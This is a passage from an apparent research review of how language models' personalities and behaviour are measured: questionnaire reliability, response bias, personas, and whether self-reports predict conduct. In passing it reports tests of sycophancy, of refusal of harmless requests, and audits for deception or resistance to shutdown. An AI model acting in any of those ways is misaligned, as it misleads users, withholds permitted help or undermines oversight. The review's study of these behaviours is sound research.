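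However, the scores varied within each model largely because the biographies varied. Each analysis covered one model playing 1,250 respondents, so it shows that a model can keep an assigned persona's answers coherent. It provides little evidence about whether the default assistant persona is stable or differs between models.

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, addressed that question more directly by testing models without an assigned persona. They combined five sets of instructions, five wordings of the statements, ten languages, five styles of answer label and two orders of the answer options, for 2,500 settings per model. Across these settings, GPT-3.5's scores on the five traits had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 in a large sample of people. Its scores also showed no significant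 change in tests every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, even though OpenAI updated the model during that time. Huang and colleagues judged the model's profile reliable.

They compare the variation within one model with the variation between people. To tell models apart, a tester also needs to know how much models differ from one another. If models differed as much as people do, with a standard deviation of 0.7, a within-model standard deviation of 0.3 would give a single measurement a reliability of 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84. If the standard deviation between models were only 0.3, the reliability would be 0.50.

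In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass test in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. In four or five of the ten possible pairs of models, the order in Spanish or French was the reverse of the order in English. Some of the pairs were close to begin with, but the reversals still show how model-by-prompt interaction can affect rankings.

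### PERSIST and the order of the questions

In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion than Huang and colleagues. They used their test suite, PERSIST, to collect more than two million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The models rated the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory and the 27 of the Short Dark Triad, which measures manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness.

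Most of the experiments used a temperature of zero, so the variation came from changes to the prompt and not from random sampling. The researchers presented the statements one at a time in a single conversation and shuffled their order 250 times, which changed what a model had already read and answered when it reached a given statement. For each statement, they calculated the standard deviation of a model's answers across the 250 runs. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Only one model of that size, Llama 3.1 405B, was in the main comparison.

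The researchers then tested several changes that might make the answers more or less stable.

| Change | Effect on the spread of answers to a statement |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing the statements as well as shuffling them | Larger in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters; no significant effect in the 19 smaller ones |
| Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation | Smaller in the four large models; larger in the 19 smaller ones |
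| Reasoning in writing before answering | Larger |
| Rewriting the statements to suit an AI system | No significant effect |
| Assigning the persona of a Buddhist monk | Smaller |
| Assigning a persona with schizophrenia | Larger |

The paraphrasing experiment used 100 versions of each statement. In the adapted questionnaire, for example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". If models had been inconsistent mainly because statements about human life made no sense for them, the adapted questionnaire should have produced steadier answers.

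Tosato and colleagues expected written reasoning to make the models' answers more consistent, but the answers varied more. The models gave different justifications in different runs and then reached different answers. In most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen models, reasoning also raised the probability the model assigned to the answer it gave, so a model can be more certain within each run while varying more between runs. Sampling probably contributed to the variation, because this experiment used a temperature of 0.6 and a long chain of reasoning gives an early random difference more chances to change the answer.

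A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3. The 0.3 that Tosato and colleagues called unstable is for single statements, whereas the 0.3 to 0.4 that Huang and colleagues called reliable is for trait scores, which average eight to ten statements. If nine answers each varied independently by 0.3, their average would vary by only 0.1. On the same scale, the spread Huang and colleagues found may therefore be the larger one. However, shuffling could move many answers in the same direction, and averaging would not remove that shift.

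There is some direct evidence that averages are more stable than the detailed pattern of answers. In *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona* (Yuan, 2026), GPT-4o played American and Chinese-American characters. Randomising the question order degraded a measure based on Big Five averages by 21% and one based on the correlations among answers by 42%.

The results from Tosato and colleagues do not establish their suggestion that current models may lack the architecture needed for consistent behaviour. They show that a model's answer to one statement depends on the preceding conversation, but a standard deviation within models cannot show whether models keep their positions relative to one another. The researchers acknowledge that part of the improvement with model size may be a ceiling effect. Larger models gave more extreme and more socially approved answers, which leaves less room for variation on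 a five-point scale.

### Separating traits from response bias

Response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the statement, is one reason a repeatable score may not measure the intended trait. On a questionnaire with mostly forward-keyed statements, where agreement raises the trait score, a model that tends to pick high numbers will consistently score high on every trait.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reverse-keyed statements to measure how much of the difference between models comes from this bias. They describe respondent *i*'s answer to statement *j* as

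*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(θᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a five-point scale, and θᵢ is the respondent's level of the trait. The key *k*ⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed statement and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias *b*ᵢ raises or lowers all the respondent's answers, and *e*ᵢⱼ is noise. With enough statements the noise averages out, and the respondent's mean answers to the two kinds of statement, before any flipping, are

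forward mean *F*ᵢ = θᵢ + *b*ᵢ

reverse mean *R*ᵢ = 2*m* − θᵢ + *b*ᵢ.

The trait moves the two means in opposite directions, while the bias moves them together. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θᵢ = *m* + (*F*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ)/2

*b*ᵢ = (*F*ᵢ + *R*ᵢ)/2 − *m*.

Suppose a model's mean answer is 4.0 for forward-keyed neuroticism statements and 3.6 for reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.0 − 3.6)/2 = 3.2, close to the midpoint, and its bias is (4.0 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.8. The model agrees both that it worries and that it stays calm. A tester who used only the forward-keyed statements would give it a neuroticism score of 4.0 and call it anxious. If the tester used only the reverse-keyed statements, the flipped score would be 6 − 3.6 = 2.4, and the model would seem calm.

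The same equations give a test for a whole group of respondents. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two means across respondents is

Cov(*F*, *R*) = σ²_b − σ²_θ,

which is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. A negative covariance means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in bias. Dividing by the variance of the means, which is σ²_b + σ²_θ for both, gives the correlation ρ. The share of the variation that comes from bias is then (1 + ρ)/2.

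Meyer and colleagues applied the test to 56 models and 20,993 people who had answered the same 300-statement inventory. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. The other four traits showed the same contrast. Depending on the trait, bias accounted for 9 to 16% of the variation between people and 81 to 90% of the variation between models.

Five models gave the same number for every statement. With those models removed, the correlations were all between +0.55 and +0.74, so bias would still account for more than three-quarters of the variation. Leaving out reverse-keyed statements that contained a negation changed the correlations very little, so difficulty with negation does not explain the result either.

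Bias was only slightly weaker in larger models. Among the 46 open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the correlation between size and bias ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 and was not significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, had less bias than the open ones. They matched the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but had about twice as much bias as the median person on openness and extraversion. A single person's estimate also contains random noise, and when Meyer and colleagues compared the models with the average person, the proprietary models had more bias on all these traits. Ten models are too few to establish how bias changes at the frontier, and developers have released more capable models since the tests in April and May 2026.

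Response bias can also explain some of the high reliability figures in earlier work. Across 29 scales and tasks, models' answers were most consistent where nearly all the items were keyed in the same direction. Cronbach's alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96 on these scales, which testers would normally take as good evidence of a single trait. Where forward- and reverse-keyed items were balanced, consistency fell to about zero. The share of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average agreement among items at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

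Some tests have the model choose between gambles instead of answering questions about risk. If option B is always the riskier gamble, a model that prefers the label B will appear to seek risk. Switching to gambles therefore doesn't remove the effect of label preference unless the tester also varies which label the riskier gamble has.

The bias was stable within each model, especially within one type of questionnaire, but some models favoured the high end of the scale and others the low end. It is therefore a real difference between models, though not one in neuroticism or risk-taking. Sycophancy is an unlikely explanation, because a habit of agreeing would push all the models the same way.

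Developers may have trained their assistants towards similar personalities, but this would explain at most part of the small share of variance due to traits. A trait that every model has to the same degree produces no variation between models. However, the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, not near a shared ideal such as high agreeableness, which suggests that the content of the statements had little effect on many of them. Meyer and colleagues caution against concluding that models have no dispositions. Statements such as "I like to go to parties" may be a poor way to detect them, and other researchers have tried different material, such as ratings of many thousands of single words.

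### A shared component across 45 questionnaires

Across a wider set of questionnaires, models differ in similar ways on tests with very different names. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, empathy, anxiety, values and well-being. They summarised each questionnaire in one score per model and then looked for principal components, which are weighted combinations of scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in these scores, and the second for 12.0%. The percentages could be quite different for individual answers.

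The component seems to partly reflect whether a model attributes inner experience to itself. Models at one end more readily endorsed statements about feeling overwhelmed or being confused about their emotions. When the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between models on a typical item fell by about 61%, with some of the largest drops on items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated a sample of the items. Items they rated as describing inner life tended to have a positive association with the component, and items they rated as making the respondent look good had a stronger negative one.

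Together, the six properties the students rated explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were tied to the component. None of the six captures a general preference for high numbers, so the component may overlap with the response bias Meyer and colleagues measured. Whatever causes the component, a model's scores for mindfulness, empathy and emotional control shouldn't count as three independent facts about its character.

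Scores on the component were not closely tied to developer. The 50 models' scores ranged from −10.34 to 8.05, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at −7.54. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest score. Two models from the same family can therefore describe themselves more differently than models from rival companies do.

Plisiecki and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, so their data also show how much sampling affects the answers. When a model received exactly the same item twice, its two answers matched 70.5% of the time. Another 35 items appeared in two questionnaires with the same scale, and the models' average answers to these items in one questionnaire correlated at 0.915 with their averages in the other. As in Epstein's work on people, averaging many unreliable responses produced a stable score.

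### Whether self-reports predict conduct

Stable self-descriptions would be useful if they predicted behaviour, because a questionnaire is much easier to run than a behaviour test. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using Big Five and self-regulation questionnaires and a set of tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyped word associations and whether the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

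Post-training made the self-reports steadier. Across six pairs of models, the versions trained to follow instructions varied 40% less in their Big Five scores than the versions without that training. But this steadiness did not carry over to behavior. In 12 instruction-trained models, only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behavior on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

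Han and colleagues also assigned personas to the models. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user's opinion. A persona meant to increase self-control did not change risk-taking in the card game. A company that customises an assistant's personality and checks the result with a questionnaire could therefore believe it had changed the assistant's behaviour when only the self-description had changed.

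A fair objection to this experiment is that broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which ask about attitudes and intentions towards one act in a particular situation. An item might ask whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game, instead of whether it is generally cautious. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

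The researchers tested 11 models in 54 settings each, varying the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt and the strategy described in the questions. When the questionnaire and the task shared one conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across three of the four tasks. For the best Big Five traits, the correlation was only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. The researchers then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

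| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one condition against the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared. The models' self-reports were fairly consistent between the two conditions, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour was not. Answering the questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict, because a model tends to adopt a way of acting after answering questions about it. The link for honesty held up much better, which is some evidence that one underlying tendency affects both self-reports and behaviour. Across all the tasks, only Claude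 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive relationship in separate conversations. Assigning personas made self-reports more consistent but did not restore the link for any of the other nine models.

The implicit-bias result was strong but in the opposite direction. Models that reported a firmer intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted this from research on people who try to suppress their biases. Still, a tester who trusted the self-reports would have ranked the settings in the wrong order.

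These correlations are within models, so they show whether a model's behavior changes along with its self-description. If a model always described itself as cautious and always acted cautiously, there would be no variation to correlate, and the method would not detect that the self-report was accurate. A separate comparison between models is needed to test whether those that describe themselves as more cautious also act more cautiously.

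Contreras (2026) made that comparison in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. To address the complaint that human questionnaires cover the wrong topics for models, Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviour that does vary among assistants, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual standards, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 for every group and correlations of at least 0.965 between scores from separate runs.

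The same models then answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times each. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 responses on the same five qualities, and three judge models rated all of them. The human ratings and the judges' ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, so the models differed in ways that observers could see. Self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Unreliable ratings lowered this correlation somewhat, but accurate self-reports could still have reached 0.55 to 0.78.

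Guardedness is the most informative case because its human ratings were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but human raters found it slightly more guarded than average. Across all 25 models, self-ratings and human ratings of guardedness correlated at −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with so few models the interval included zero. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote.

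For responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same models. The difference was only just significant in a single test, so it needs to be replicated. If the result holds, language models may share an idea of a responsive assistant that could shape both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. Checking a questionnaire against judge models alone would then make it look more valid than it is.

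### The case for questionnaires

Serapio-García defends psychological testing as a way to check whether an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour. Without such checks, Serapio-García argues in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, regulators would not know what they were measuring or enforcing. The later studies largely support this argument, even though they undermine many of the scores. They found the response bias and the gap between self-report and conduct by using reverse-keyed items and comparisons with observed behaviour, which are standard tools of psychological testing.

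Personas assigned in a prompt can also affect more than questionnaire answers. Serapio-García and colleagues found that changing a model's measured personality changed the social media posts it wrote. This is compatible with Han and colleagues' finding that personas had little effect on sycophancy or risk-taking, because a persona might change a model's writing style without changing its decisions. Verbosity, which Contreras's questionnaire predicted best, is also part of style. The evidence is thin, but questionnaires may be more informative about a model's style than about its judgement or values.

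Better design could remove some of these faults. Using equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items cancels a constant response bias in the trait score. Meyer and colleagues suggest that reversing the answer scale for half the items might do the same without new statements, but they have not tested this. Averaging over many items, orders and wordings would reduce the instability that Tosato and colleagues found. Questions about the specific behaviour being tested are better than questions about broad traits, and testers should ask them in a separate conversation from the behaviour test so that the answers cannot influence it.

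None of these changes guarantees an accurate self-report. Contreras used specific items, about half of them reverse-keyed, and averaged 30 answers to each, but the scores failed to predict most of what people saw. The results also depended on the form of the question. When Contreras instead described a situation and offered four possible responses, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on agree-or-disagree statements about the same subjects, with an average correlation of −0.07. Contreras therefore recommends basing claims about a model's caution or deference on rated samples of its behaviour rather than on its own account.

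## Experiments that cross models, prompts and repeated samples

The disputed-arithmetic example used invented variances, but several studies published in 2026 estimate the same kinds of components from real responses. They give the same prompts to many models and sample each model-prompt pair repeatedly.

### Creativity and values

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to list creative uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and ran each one 100 times on each model, for 12,000 responses in all. The baseline prompt was a plain instruction, and four others changed it slightly, for example by rephrasing it or adding typos. The other five used techniques meant to improve the answers, such as asking the model to think step by step or telling it that it was the most creative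 person on the planet.

Software scored every idea for originality from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged these scores within each response and also counted its ideas. Fitting the crossed random-effects model to each measure gave these shares.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
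| Repeated samples | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Haase and colleagues use "within-LLM variance" only for the last row. If prompts and interactions also count, within-model variation makes up 59% of the variance in originality and 49% in the number of ideas.

With these shares, a ranking by originality from one response per model would have a generalizability coefficient of 0.64. Taking 100 responses to the same prompt would raise it only to 0.77, while taking one response to each of ten prompts would raise it to 0.95. Using a single prompt is risky because a model's rank can depend on the prompt. Grok 4.1 ranked first for originality when told it was the most creative person on the planet and 11th when told to think step by step, although Gemini 3 Pro came first or second on every prompt.

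The "most creative person" prompt made all 12 models produce fewer ideas, and the overall average fell from 58 to 20. Prompts still account for only 4.2% of the variance in the number of ideas, because the models' own averages ranged from 11 for Mistral Nemo to 158 for GPT 5.2. For originality, the small share of variance due to sampling applies to whole responses. Each response's score is an average over about 48 ideas, and single ideas would vary more.

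The published 95% interval for the model share, 40.3 to 41.6%, greatly understates the uncertainty. Haase and colleagues calculated it by resampling responses within each combination of model and prompt, so it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from which models were chosen. Gemini 3 Pro scored so high that, based on the published averages, leaving it out would cut the model share to roughly 25% and raise the prompt share to nearly 50%.

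Some of these measures are more relevant to character than others. No prompt specified how many ideas to give, so the count reflects a model's manner, much as verbosity does. Originality is closer to a skill, and the task doesn't test honesty or caution. The researchers chose an open-ended task because it allows many acceptable answers. Sampling probably matters less when a model has a firm view, as in Parikh's pressure scenes, where repeated runs usually got the same label.

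Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested values more directly by asking 12 models ten questions from an international survey, on subjects such as trust, national pride and abortion. They measured sampling noise with ten random seeds and the effect of wording with 30 system prompts in three tones. They added the two standard deviations and divided the sum by the standard deviation between the models' averages. This ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a well-known map of national cultures, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by just 0.1.

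A ratio of 1 still means a reliability of 0.50 to 0.67 for a single answer, depending on how the noise divides between seeds and wordings, and averaging over many wordings would raise it. The answers may also reflect how each model portrays a typical person more than its default persona, because the system prompts told the models that they were human beings.

### Ratings of 100,000 words

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate words rather than answer questions about themselves. The models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including how exciting, funny, masculine or morally relevant each word is. All the models ran at a temperature of 1.0 and rated each word five times per scale, which produced 74.9 million ratings.

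The analysis uses the same equation as the invented example of disputed answers, with words in place of prompts. Kriegmair and Wulff use "consensus" for the word effect, "bias" for the model effect and "idiosyncrasy" for the model-by-word interaction.

Suppose ratings on a seven-point scale from feminine to masculine average 4.0 overall, and the average for "hammer" across models is 5.5. A model whose ratings average 4.3, which is 0.3 above the overall average, would be expected to give "hammer" 5.8. If its average rating for "hammer" is 6.4, its idiosyncrasy for the word is 0.6. A single rating of 6 from that model would then have a residual of −0.4.

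Averaged over the 14 scales, consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance, idiosyncrasy for 16.9%, and bias and sampling noise together for the remaining 51%. Idiosyncrasy was lowest, at 4.8%, for how positive or negative a word is, and highest, at 34.0%, for gender association. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from several providers scored the same calls, and differences between the calls likewise accounted for only 34.4% of the variance. That analysis could not separate a model's particular reaction to a call from noise.

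Kriegmair and Wulff checked whether idiosyncrasy could be due to chance by simulating data without it and fitting the same equation, 100 times per scale. Idiosyncrasy's share never exceeded 0.033% in these simulations. But with over five million ratings per scale, even a trivial difference between models would pass this test.

The other check is more informative. It used each model's idiosyncrasies on 13 scales to predict its idiosyncrasies on the remaining one, then repeated the prediction using other models' idiosyncrasies. A model's own data explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as other models' data, so its idiosyncrasies on different scales are connected in a way that is partly specific to that model. The ratio does not show how good the predictions were, since explaining 40% of the variance against 20% would give the same ratio as 4% against 2%.

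Wording could still account for some of the idiosyncrasy. Each scale had a single prompt template, except that the positivity scale combined two. If a new template raised all of one model's ratings equally, the change would appear as bias. If it changed the model's ratings of some words but not others, the change would appear as idiosyncrasy. The estimated variance is therefore

σ²(model × word) + σ²(model × word × template),

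and 16.9% is best treated as an upper estimate of the share that would survive rewording. The prediction check offers some reassurance, because the templates differed between scales and a quirk of one template could not explain deviations that recur under others. But every template asked for a bare number, and most described the task as an experiment. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the idiosyncrasies persist in richer contexts.

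Idiosyncrasy may also include some response style, because the bias term captures only a constant shift. A model that uses the ends of the scale more than others do will rate masculine words higher and feminine words lower without changing its average, and this will count as idiosyncrasy. Misunderstanding a word could have a similar effect. A model that has learned only one meaning of an unusual word could deviate on several scales at once, and so pass the prediction check, without having a distinctive attitude.

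### Assigned personas

Much of the team behind the plastic-bottle experiment also tested prompts that assign a persona. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play an adult with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) symptoms. They worded each persona three ways and ran each version 50 times on each model. They also ran each model 50 times with no persona, for a total of 3,473 usable conversations.

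In each conversation, the model described a typical workday and completed a 12-item symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Without seeing the persona, three judge models rated the workday story on an observer's version of the questionnaire. On a sample of 20 stories, the judges' average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

The assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and 89.5% of the variance in observer ratings. The choice of model accounted for 0.3% and 2.6% respectively, and the wording of the persona for less than 1% of each. The researchers attribute most of the remaining 6.8% and 7.2% to differences between repeated conversations.

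Those remainders also contain interactions, because the statistical model had no terms for them. For example, a persona that gave symptom levels as numbers produced lower self-report scores than a written description when the symptoms were moderate (15.1 against 21.1), but higher scores when they were severe (30.1 against 28.2). The analysis counts this reversal as residual variation, although it would recur in every repetition. Variation between conversations with the same model and the same persona text therefore accounted for less than 7% of the total variation.

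The test's design also explains part of the personas' large effect. The "high" persona describes a character who often loses focus, forgets appointments and interrupts people, and the questionnaire covers symptoms like these, so a model can score as intended by answering from the description. The results show that the models reliably follow a persona, but not that they would keep to it in matters the description leaves out.

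A second experiment followed 1,370 conversations with a neutral partner for 18 turns, collecting self-reports and observer ratings at turns 6, 12 and 18. Self-reports for the "high" persona hardly changed, from 28.2 to 28.4, while observer ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 but by only 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Turn number accounted for none of the variance in self-reports and, despite the drop, only 1.3% of the variance in observer ratings.

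The models had the persona description whenever they filled in the questionnaire, which could explain why their self-reports stayed the same. Observer ratings declined, perhaps because the models drifted back towards their default manner or because the conversation moved to subjects where symptoms had less chance to show. The judges also agreed less as the text grew longer, with their intraclass correlation falling from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, so some of the decline may be due to less reliable ratings.

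### Why the model's share varies so much

Model choice explains half the variance in one of these studies and almost none in another, even though the creativity study included all seven models from the persona study, one of them in a slightly different version. The main reason is that each share is a fraction of the total variance, which depends on how widely the researchers vary everything else.

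The published averages and standard deviations from both studies make it possible to calculate the model's share with less variation in the prompts.

| Outcome | Prompts included | Model's share |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | All ten | 41% |
| Originality | Baseline and four minor variations | 66% |
| Self-reported symptoms | All persona conditions | 0.3% |
| Self-reported symptoms | No persona | 57% |
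| Observer-rated symptoms | All persona conditions | 2.6% |
| Observer-rated symptoms | No persona | 67% |

In the observer ratings with no persona, the variance between the models' averages was about 2.3 out of a total of 3.4, which gives the 67%. Across the whole experiment, the personas moved average ratings from 0.35 to 20.0 and raised the total variance to about 80. A between-model variance of 2.3 is less than 3% of that total, close to the published figure, so the models' share could have fallen this far even if they differed as much as before.

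For self-reports, the larger total is only part of the explanation. The variance between models with no persona was about 12, which would still be almost 10% of the total across all conditions, far more than 0.3%. The models' order also changed with the persona. DeepSeek V3.2 reported the fewest symptoms by default (an average of 7.9) and nearly the most when playing the "high" persona (30.7). Differences that change direction between personas largely cancel in a model's overall average, so they are counted in the residual.

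A persona matters more when the test measures a quality the persona describes. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) simulated a social network in which language models played personas taken from Moltbook, a real network for AI agents. It measured how many comments each agent's posts attracted, which the personas did not specify. When two models shared the network, the model behind an agent accounted for 10.2% of the variance in comments and its persona for 8.6%. With four models, the model accounted for 31.7% and the persona for 5.6%.

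The rise from 10.2% to 31.7% may be due as much to which models took part as to how many. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received the most comments and Magistral Small the fewest. All the four-model networks contained both, while most two-model networks contained only one or neither. Still, the contrast with the ADHD study shows that a persona can determine nearly all of a model's score on the trait it describes but have little influence on how others respond to the model's posts.

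People's answers depend much less on the traits in a persona than models' answers do. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared people's survey answers with those of models assigned personas. After accounting for the persona variables, the remaining variance, as a fraction of the variance in people's answers, was 0.81 for people, 0.26 for Gemini and 0.15 for GPT-5-mini. Models given the same persona tend to answer more alike than people who share those traits. A persona's 90% share of the variance in a model experiment therefore isn't evidence that the same traits matter that much in people.

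The shares from designs that use ordinary wordings and assign no persona are the most relevant to how much default character differs between models. In the data above, those shares are between about half and two-thirds. They cover only creativity and ADHD symptoms, and the no-persona figures come from seven models and a single prompt, so they include any unusual reactions to that prompt. The much lower shares are more relevant to how predictable a product will be when operators can assign any persona.

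### Reconciling individuality with response bias

The word ratings suggest that models judge things in individual ways, but Meyer and colleagues traced 81 to 90% of the variation between models on a personality inventory to response bias. The findings are compatible because averaging affects response bias and individual judgment differently.

Suppose models differ in response bias with a variance of 0.25 on a five-point scale, and their idiosyncratic reactions to individual statements have a variance of 0.50. Averaging over 30 forward-keyed statements leaves the bias variance unchanged but reduces the idiosyncratic variance to 0.50/30, or about 0.017. Bias then makes up 94% of the variance in average scores, compared with a third of the variance in answers to a single statement.

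In Meyer and colleagues' equation, these particular reactions fall under the noise term *e*ᵢⱼ. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero to remove sampling noise, so much of what remains in that term should be how models respond to particular statements. Some of these responses are common to all the models, because the equation has no term for consensus.

Consistency almost vanished on questionnaires with balanced keying, and Meyer and colleagues found the same drop under all ten ways of presenting the questions they tried, including with earlier questions visible and with the answer options reversed. If the models' reactions to single statements all pushed a trait score in the same direction, averaging would not remove them. A model that reacted warmly to every statement about company, for example, would score high on extraversion. The reactions may be real, but they do not match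 the traits the questionnaires were written to measure.

The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that people's personalities lie partly in stable patterns of reaction to particular situations. A person might always be talkative with friends and silent with superiors, and an average talkativeness score wouldn't show this. Kriegmair and Wulff likewise locate individuality in the interaction between respondent and situation.

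An unusual reaction to one word is still too narrow to count as character, which has to extend across many situations. The evidence for character would be stronger if a model's deviations grouped by theme, for example if it rated obedience, loyalty and duty as more morally relevant than other models did, and if those ratings predicted how it handled a user's request to break a rule. The prediction check does not establish either point, because it compared different scales for the same words rather than related words on the same scale, and it did not measure how the models behaved.

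The labels can also mislead in the other direction, because on some scales what a study calls bias may be part of a model's character. The plastic-bottle study counts a model's general tendency to score high as a real difference between models, while the word study calls the same mathematical term bias. The models differed considerably in how strongly they related words in general to morality. Some models may simply tend to choose high numbers, or they may treat more things as morally significant, which would be a broad tendency of the kind people call character. Reversing the scale for half the words, as Meyer and colleagues suggest for questionnaires, would help to tell these explanations apart.

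Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that identified with 97.1% accuracy which of five models had written a text. Kriegmair and Wulff attribute most of this success to characteristic phrases and formatting, which they compare to response styles on a questionnaire. In the simulated social network, Roytburg and Ippolito could identify the model from its wording 92% of the time, but the persona only 33% of the time. A model's writing style therefore seems to persist when it is assigned a persona. It is harder to tell from text features whether its judgement also persists. Testing that requires situations in which models have to choose what to do.

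## What behaviour tests and alignment audits show

A behaviour test puts a model in a set situation and scores what it does. The situation may be a single question with a tempting wrong answer, or a long simulated task that the model could sabotage. An alignment audit is a behaviour test that looks for conduct the developer would not want, such as deception or resistance to being shut down. The main weakness of questionnaires is that they rely on the model's description of itself. Behaviour tests avoid this, but their scores still depend on the situations, the software around the model and the judge.

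Stable behaviour can mean several things. A model's average score may stay the same between rounds of testing, it may keep its place in a ranking of models, or it may do the same thing each time it meets a particular case. A model that gives in to half of all users has a steady average even if nobody can predict which half. If new software lowers every model's score by ten points, the averages change but the ranking does not. And a model that behaves with perfect predictability in each of a hundred cases may still rank differently against other models when tested on another hundred.

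### Six models in four configurations

For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages. Many of the passages don't contain the answer, so a biased model may rely on a stereotype. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. Requests from XSTest and OR-Bench test whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound harmful. In the sycophancy benchmark, a user describes their views and asks for an opinion, and the model passes if it doesn't simply pick the answer that suits the user.

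Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, which separate calls answer without seeing the original question. A final call, which does see the original question, combines the answers.

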